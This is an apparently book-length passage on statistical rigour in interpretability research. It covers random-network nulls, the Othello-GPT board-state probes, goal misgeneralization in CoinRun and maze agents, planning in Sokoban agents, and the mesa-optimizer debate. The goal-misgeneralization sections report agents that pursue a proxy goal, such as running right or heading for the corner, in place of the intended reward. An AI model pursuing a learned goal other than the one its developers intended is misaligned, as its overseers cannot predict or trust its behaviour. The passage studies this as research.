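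The polytopes are no more surprising, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and random points in so many dimensions almost never lie in one plane. The probability of finding these shapes is close to 1 whether or not the words form a real category, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The models may still represent categories in some orderly way, but these two patterns are not evidence of it.

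### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places such results in a general account of how interpretability goes wrong. It describes four failure modes. One is taking the fact that a concept can be read from a network as proof that the network computes it. Another is estimation error, which covers results that vary with the seed or the sample, and failures to correct for running many tests. The third is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. The fourth is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

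The simplest example in the paper is an estimation error. The researchers fed 300 film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and found some correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive that passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Among 1,000 independent correlations, about 50 would pass by chance, so a standard correction for multiple tests removes the problem. The correction doesn't help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper proposes a Monte Carlo test for these cases.

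Take some score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for B randomised copies. If N of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + N) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the copies, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the B + 1 networks. With 20 copies, its chance of coming first is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. If three copies matched or beat the trained network, p would be 4/21, or about 0.19. Twenty copies are therefore just enough for a single test at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and corrects for this by dividing the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 copies. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each copy needs fewer copies because it requires only one test.

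The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised copies. Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. This can happen because the probe read the average of the activations for all the words in a review, and that average reflects which words the review contains even when the weights are random. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

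The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison shows what the layers add. The 45% explained by the embeddings may also be a product of training.

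Full randomisation is one of the nulls that the paper recommends. The paper advises researchers to say which null they chose, because what a null can test depends on what it leaves intact.

| Null | What it can test |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Whether the finding requires training at all |
| One block of layers random | Whether it depends on what that block learned |
| Activations randomly rotated | Whether it depends on individual neurons |
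| Labels shuffled | Whether the method would find it for arbitrary categories |
| Partly trained copy | Whether it had formed by that point in training |

Golechha and colleagues' random concepts are similar to shuffled labels. The rotation null is useful for claims about single neurons but not for ordinary linear probes, which work equally well on rotated activations. Most of these comparisons take little compute, since rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network, and researchers can often reuse saved activations.

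### Several explanations that fit

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because neither more data of the same kind nor a better estimate of uncertainty will remove it. In its worked example, a network takes an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find the circuit responsible for the output, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone passes this test, as do B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

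A different intervention breaks the tie. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if B alone were responsible. Doing the same to B rules out A alone, so only the circuit with both units remains. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but finding it in a large network with backup routes that operate only in some contexts is an unsolved problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively for explanations of a single behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks, and many circuits remained after they required both accuracy and minimal size.

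The paper answers several objections to its statistical approach. One is that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and probes of limited capacity, have been statistical, and that researchers introduced them case by case. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm, however hard it is to find. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that the evidence must still single out that algorithm. Appeals to simplicity help, but they can't separate one candidate algorithm from another. Descriptive statistics alone can support claims about correlations, but not the claim that a component carries out a certain step.

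The most practical objection is that explanations only have to be useful. The paper agrees that usefulness matters but argues that a benchmark without a null can also mislead. For example, nearly random directions did well on causal editing, which is a test of usefulness. A fair test would compare the explanation with a simpler method for the same job, and that comparison is itself a kind of null. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, from these demands.

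### Needing training and being rewarded

A finding that also holds in random networks loses its value as evidence about the objective, but the objective may still favor what was found. Predicting the next word requires knowing which words came before, so the objective rewards a language model for keeping track of tokens. Random layers already do this, but if they didn't, training would probably have taught the model to.

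Passing the test is also inconclusive, because a structure can require training and still be incidental. The most abstract features in Heap and colleagues' trained models require training, since they have no counterpart in the random models. The large values that Adam creates in the residual stream also require training, but they are incidental.

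## The board state inside a network that plays Othello

One of the most closely studied claims about a world model concerns a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers have read the board state from the model's activations, edited that representation, and traced which parts of the training signal produced it. "World model" here means a representation of the current board, whereas the world-model theorem concerned how an environment changes.

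### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A game has at most 60 moves, and a disc can change colour many times.

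Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move enters the network as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, such as "C4". The input doesn't indicate that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that discs change colour. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

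The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy had an error rate of 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, so we can use the forward inference to predict that a good network will encode them. This doesn't imply that the network will encode every disc's colour after every move, because many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next.

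### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations, while their non-linear probe is a small two-layer network. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
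| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares, and a probe on the random network does much better. Random layers preserve a good deal of information about which moves the players have made, and therefore about which squares are full. A probe that identified the full squares perfectly but guessed their colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47%, or about 24% of all squares. The error rate for the random network is close to this, so training mainly adds information about the colours.

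The non-linear result is good evidence that the network encodes the board state. Richens and colleagues point out that with any supervised probe, the world model might be in the network, in the probe or partly in each. A non-linear probe trained on the true boards could work out some of the colours itself. But the same kind of probe did badly on the random network, so it can't be working out most of the colours on its own.

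Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, eased this worry by finding a linear code. They relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. Linear probes were 75.0% accurate with black and white labels and 99.6% accurate with the new ones. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so no single direction in the activations stands for black in this code. Othello's rules treat the two players alike, so the network can predict legal moves without recording which player is black.

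Their own random-network baseline is less useful than the untrained-network comparison in Li and colleagues' paper, because almost any trained network would beat it. It scored between 34% and 37%, while predicting each square's most common state at that point in the game, without using the network at all, would score 61.8%.

Similar results exist for other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that a linear board representation appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and strengthens with depth. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites comparable probing results for chess, but warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound.

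### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board state by changing that state. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they ran the network partway, adjusted its activations until the probe classified the disc as black, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

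The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 ordinary positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results by simply adding directions to the activations. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

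These results strongly support the claim that the network uses its representation of the board. It could not rely on a list of memorised openings and replies to predict moves on a board that can't occur. However, the edits work only if researchers make them in several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, which suggests that the network also holds the information elsewhere or computes it again.

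The network may not always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board did. This became more common as the game went on, and it persisted when they checked only a minimum set of squares that made each move legal. Edits still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, perhaps including a simpler one for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

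There is also some evidence about how the network represents changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting it changed the predictions roughly as it should, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) extends this work by studying how to detect rule violations from the activations of the same kind of network.

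Defenders of the world-model claim can use the edits to rebut a sceptic who thinks the network has only memorised surface patterns in the move lists. But they can't use them to defend the origin claim, because the same edits would have had the same effects if engineers had written the board representation into the weights by hand.

Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular because they presuppose a causal world model. This worry would matter more if the edits had failed, since a failed edit would not have shown that the network lacked a representation of the board. A network can track the board accurately and still respond badly to activations unlike any it produces in normal play.

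Li and colleagues also used edits to map how much each square affects a predicted move. In the synthetic network, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it were predicting strategic play. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the synthetic network's goal from its maps alone. A comparison supports this backward inference, since the two networks share an architecture and differ in their training games. Because both encode the board, finding a board would not tell an observer which network was which, but the way the squares affect the predictions might.

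### Different move orders, same board

A high rate of legal predictions can be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

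They therefore test longer continuations. In the compression test, two different move orders lead to the same board, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the boards differ, so some continuations should be legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. They also replace 10% of the network's moves with random legal ones and check whether it still produces a legal game.

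| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games after replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network passes almost perfectly, and the championship network fails. Vafa and colleagues say that earlier tests did not reveal this difference, but Li and colleagues had already reported that the championship network made far more illegal predictions and encoded the board less accurately.

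The compression score of zero is partly due to a strict test. The network counts as accepting a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%, and one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations fails it. Experts might play some legal moves less than 1% of the time, so even a good predictor of expert play could put a move above the threshold after one move order and below it after another that reaches the same board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls such thresholds sensitive and tests networks with adversarial sequences instead. The replacement test doesn't have this problem, and the championship network did very badly on it. That network's training set was also nearly 180 times smaller, so either a shortage of games or the absence of random moves could explain the failure.

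The same paper shows that a network can encode a state without using it consistently. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 on compression. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds.

### Boards that allow the same moves

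In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a trained network relies on when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it assigned to other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network groups games by board, two move orders that lead to the same board should receive the same label, and different boards should often receive different ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

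The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. At least by this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to treat the board as the relevant unit.

The measure may understate the abilities of a network that encodes the board square by square. Such a network would represent two nearly identical boards in nearly the same way, so it would tend to give them the same label, which would be an error whenever their random labels differed. Results on more natural tasks were much better. When the networks learned to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights, so training on moves had left useful information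 about the board.

Vafa and colleagues then divided pairs of different boards by whether they allowed the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at separating boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at separating boards with different ones, and four other architectures showed the same pattern. This makes sense because telling apart two boards with the same legal moves does not improve the immediate prediction. The team also trained a network to draw the board. When it drew the wrong board, that board often still had the correct legal moves.

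However, this tendency explains little of the transformer's overall difficulty. Its score across all pairs of different boards was 0.624, almost identical to its score for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves can have made up only about 1% of the pairs. Two boards with the same legal moves may also match in more squares than other pairs do, which would make them harder for any network to separate. Vafa and colleagues report this split only for networks trained on moves, so we can't use an untrained network as a baseline to estimate how much of the gap comes from this resemblance.

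They conclude that the network behaves as though it had learned heuristics for the task, and they cite earlier work that described Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues the opposite, that language models trained on Othello learn the game's dynamics and rules instead of memorising patterns. The disagreement is partly about how consistent a representation must be to count as a world model. A network can encode 99% of squares correctly and use them to choose moves, yet still not rely on the board state when it learns new tasks.

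### Three sources of the training signal

If the next move doesn't reward tracking a certain disc, it is puzzling that a probe can still read the disc's colour. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the gradient into parts. Let r be the activations at one layer after move i. Training can shape r in three ways:

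- The direct part comes from predicting the very next move with the help of r.
- The pre-cached part comes from predicting later moves, because attention allows the network to draw on r again at those points.
- The shared part comes from everything that doesn't pass through r. The network applies the same weights after every move, so a change that improves its computations elsewhere also changes r.

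To separate the parts, write Lⱼ for the loss on the prediction made after move j. Then calculate each gradient a second time with r held constant, which blocks every path that runs through r. Calling this second version Lⱼ*, the parts are

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over later moves j > i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all moves

The three add up exactly to the full gradient.

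Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea by blocking parts of the gradient in toy tasks. In one task, each sequence has ten random symbols followed by ten drawn from whichever symbols were most common in the first half. Predicting the second half requires a running record of the most common symbols, which doesn't help predict the first half. To block pre-caching, the team used what they call myopic training, which stops gradients from later losses from flowing back through attention to earlier positions. To block sharing, they used one set of weights for the first half and another for the second.

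During the first half, probes read the running record least reliably when both blocks were in place, and removing either block made it easier to read. Training with both blocks is close to a matched-training null, because the architecture and data stay the same but the weights for the first half get no reward from the second.

In a harder task, the second half consists of the symbols that most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve it, the network must mark every symbol that follows an "A" in an early layer, but this helps only with later predictions. Networks trained myopically never learned the task, whether or not they shared weights.

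For Othello, the team measured what each part of the gradient contributed instead of blocking parts of it. They trained a six-layer network on 5.12 million random games and fitted a linear probe for each square. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with the games in the same order. At every step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the activations along the probe's direction towards their final values. They left out empty squares and counted any other square as useful if changing its disc's colour would change the set of legal next moves.

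The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part. A positive number means that it helped to form the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

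For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the shared and pre-cached parts are positive. This explains why probes can read these squares, though less accurately than the useful ones. At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared part is about 6.4 and the pre-cached part 1.8, so weight sharing seems to matter much more than preparation for later moves.

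Rofin and colleagues present this as an explanation for the fragility of Othello-GPT's world model. It fits the 2025 finding about boards with the same legal moves better than it fits the 2024 tests, which the network trained on synthetic games passed. The intervals come from a single training run and the 16 central squares, so they don't show how much the results would vary between networks. The definition of a useful square may also exclude squares that a network uses. If two separate lines of discs each make a move legal, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal, so the disc may count as useless even though a network that checks every line would use it.

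### Useless for the next move, but still rewarded

A feature that doesn't help with the next move can still serve the training objective, which covers every prediction in the game. If a disc has no effect on the legal moves now but will determine whether a move is legal three turns later, the objective rewards recording its colour now, provided that the network uses the record later. Such pre-cached features are therefore adaptive, and a researcher who considered only the next move would wrongly call them incidental.

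Learning that comes through shared weights is closer to incidental structure. The reward leads the network to develop weights that work out a disc's colour when it matters. The architecture uses the same weights after every move, so they also work out the colour when nothing rewards it. Similarly, male mammals have nipples because selection favours them in females and the two sexes share most of their early development.

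However, the shared part includes every path that avoids r, so it doesn't measure by-products alone. Some of its signal may reward the same board representation in other layers or after other moves. The result therefore supports an origin claim about the board representation as a whole much more strongly than it supports the claim that the objective rewarded representing a particular disc at a particular moment.

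The balance between the three parts is different in language models. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but had little effect on how well probes could read parts of speech and other simple grammar. The models seem to learn those features mostly from predicting the immediate next word. A feature that tracked the model's position in the story depended more on pre-caching.

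Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues removed SAE features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features related to code or formal structure were especially common at both extremes of this comparison. The method estimates the balance only near the finished weights, as they acknowledge, so it is better evidence of what a feature does now than of how it arose.

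A control for Othello-GPT's representation of colour would be a network with the same architecture, trained on a game in which colour never affects which moves are legal. For example, players could take any empty square next to an occupied one, while discs still changed colour under the usual rule. Tracking colours would then not help the network predict the next move or any later one. If Othello-GPT represents colours because they help it predict legal moves, the probes' error rate should rise in the control towards the roughly 25% seen in a random network. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes such experiments easier because it provides a public game engine and transformers already trained on single games and on mixtures of games.

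## Goals inside game-playing agents

Researchers could check every Othello-GPT probe against the true board, but they have no equivalent record of an agent's learned goal. They have to infer the goal from what the agent does, and, as with the green exits, behaviour in training may fit more than one goal. To tell the goals apart, they have to create a new situation in which those goals would lead to different actions.

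### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could earn the same reward by trying to go right as by trying to get the coin.

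When the team moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often their agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and found that it missed visible coins less often. The difference might reflect a weak attraction to coins. But *CoinRun* (2023) warns against inferring much from such differences. Its standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

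Even within one agent, the same reward led to two different substitutes for the coin. These agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An actor aiming for the states the critic rated highest would stop at the wall, but when the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

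A perfect training score was equally likely under "get the coin" and "go right", so its likelihood ratio was 1, and the reward could not have determined which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to find some solutions more readily than others. Going right may be easier to learn because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

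### A preference that changes with the random seed

In a second game, the same team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a general preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more accidental cause. They first noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents.

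One batch contained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. Most chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many chose the line and many others the gem.

The explanation seems to be that the agents receive each image as three separate grids of red, green and blue brightness. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either, and it will also respond to lines in the colour of the grid it relies on. Against a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. "Yellow things" would therefore be the wrong description of many of these agents' goals, although it fits their behaviour in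 training perfectly.

Testing a few seeds may not reveal the full range of goals that agents can learn. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who examined 20 of them would have had about a 4% chance of including that agent.

### Two goals that agree in 99% of episodes

Training rarely makes two goals agree perfectly, but a small disagreement may have little effect on the reward. Suppose that the coin lies at the end of the level in 99% of episodes and somewhere else in 1%. One agent heads for the coin. Another runs right and misses every coin that isn't at the end. Both get past the obstacles 95% of the time. Their average rewards are

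coin-seeker: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

right-runner: 10 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 9.405

The difference is 0.095 points, while luck makes the score of a single episode vary by more than 2 points. We would need about 4,600 episodes from each agent to distinguish their average scores at two standard errors. A slight difference in ability could also reverse the order. If running right is easier to learn, and the right-runner gets past the obstacles 96% of the time, it earns 10 × 0.96 × 0.99 = 9.504 points, more than the other agent.

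However, a small difference in average reward can have a large effect over a long training run. In the 1% of episodes where the goals disagree, one agent can earn 10 points and the other nothing. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing moved coins. Their runs lasted 200 million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, so an agent would have encountered a moved coin in at least roughly 4,000 episodes. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to pursue coins anywhere.

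In another, less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of disagreement needed to correct a goal therefore varies by task.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

If researchers could find a goal inside a network, they might be able to predict its behaviour in untested situations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alexander Turner, tried this with one of the cheese-seeking agents. In training, the cheese had always been in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

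When the cheese was away from the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

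They then looked for the cheese goal in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations corresponding to places in the maze. They visually identified 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and tested them by replacing their activations with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

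The team also repeated the swap with 11 randomly chosen channels, averaging the change in the agent's action probabilities over every square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the chosen channels had more effect when the cheese's position changed, as expected if they track the cheese. But most of their effect occurred even when the position stayed the same, so they also carry other information that affects the agent's behavior.

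In one experiment, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a single point in channel 55, to a high value often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze. The team measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct route to a target. The average over all targets in mid-sized mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per step, so on a ten-step route they correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly, although an agent that strays can still arrive. Redirection worked best for targets near the path to the top-right corner and became less reliable further away. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

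These results support the claim that the network uses the channels to steer. It is less clear whether the channels represent a goal. The team calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding an extra copy did not make the agent more likely to seek it. This could be because the channels carry the cheese's location, while other parts of the network determine how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. We would then know where the agent's information about the cheese is, but not why the agent sometimes prefers the corner.

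Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, with the cheese confined to a corner region that ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. The two networks with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area, whereas the others did. Those two are close to a matched-training null, because they had the same reward and architecture as the others but could learn almost nothing from the cheese's position beyond where the corner was. This suggests that the other agents learned to seek cheese because doing so earned reward when its position varied. With only one network per region size, chance differences between seeds could still explain part of the pattern. Looking for cheese-tracking channels in the 1 × 1 network would extend the comparison from behaviour to structure.

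### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine agents called DRCs, recurrent networks that typically run three layers three times before each move. DRCs have no built-in game simulator or search procedure, yet they solve more levels when forced to wait a few steps before moving.

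Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such an agent, which solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on. For each square, their linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw picture of the board. The table gives the F1 score at the best layer, averaged across the five answers. A perfect score is 1.

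| What the probe predicts | Area it reads | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Together, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and change when they turn out to be blocked. The routes still form when the researchers remove the agent from the board. They improve when the agent waits for extra steps, and longer problems require more waiting. In levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor, the agent solved at least half without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to solve that many when it was 14 squares long.

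To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to its activations, trying to make it take a longer route than usual. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
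| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often. Each level had a short route and a long one, so disturbing the agent on the short route may sometimes have been enough to make it take the long one. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the whole 56.2% success rate in the first layer to the plan.

Interventions were less successful on ordinary hard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could change a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. By the same measures, they could change the agent's own direction 7.1% and 20.7% of the time, even though the probe had predicted it fairly well. The agent therefore seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will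 go.

A year later, some of the same researchers found that they could read the plans without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent movement in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other 37 channels. To control for the number of channels, they erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

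### What the Sokoban controls rule out

The controls in these studies mostly support claims about what the networks encode and use. The raw-board baseline shows that the probes aren't computing the agent's plans themselves, but it is a weak null for the network. A single square of the raw board contains no information about its neighbours, whereas the layers of a DRC mix information from nearby squares even with random weights. An untrained network would be a stronger null. Researchers could record the trained agent's games, feed the same boards to a copy with random weights, and probe that copy for the trained agent's future moves.

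Bush and colleagues also probed copies of the agent saved during training. As the probes' scores rose, so did the number of additional levels the agent could solve when given extra time to compute. We would expect this if the agent uses these plans, but almost any two abilities that improve with training will rise together. Early in training, the agent may also behave more erratically, which would make its future moves harder to predict whether or not it plans.

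The result does not seem to depend on one particular set of starting weights, because the 2025 study found similar channels in four other networks. It also does not depend entirely on the DRC design, since both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study report evidence of plans in a ResNet, a standard image-processing network. In all of these comparisons, however, training still rewarded planning. A matched-training null could use a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes, so that no mistake is permanent. If equally detailed plans appeared in that agent, the danger of irreversible mistakes would not be their cause.

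Reward quite plausibly produced the plans, because looking ahead clearly helps in Sokoban. But different goals can produce the same plan. In training, targets were always the places where boxes earned reward, and they always looked the same. An agent whose goal was to put boxes on targets would therefore have made the same plans in training as one whose goal was to put boxes on anything that looked like a target.

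### Does training favour internal search?

Planning matters to a wider dispute about whether training tends to produce networks that search for ways to achieve an explicit internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls such networks mesa-optimizers. It argues that training favours them because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure with an objective is a compact way to generate the very complex behaviour that some tasks require. For instance, a short chess program can search for good moves in any position, but a table of good moves for every position would be impossibly large. John Wentworth has argued that this preference for simplicity probably rules out an agent that runs on a collection of separate habits, because habits take much more space to describe.

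*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay in reply, objects that this argument measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time. Search makes a program shorter but requires more computation. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is a very short sorting program but is impractically slow. Engineers fix a network's layers and operations before training, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to get the best performance from that amount of computation. Computation used to consider bad options cannot be used to improve the choice directly. The essay adds that gradient descent puts little or no pressure on networks to have short descriptions, so the shorter program does not make up for the extra computation.

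With four possible moves per step, there are over a million ways to play the next ten steps of Sokoban, but a typical DRC has only nine layers of computation in which to choose a move.

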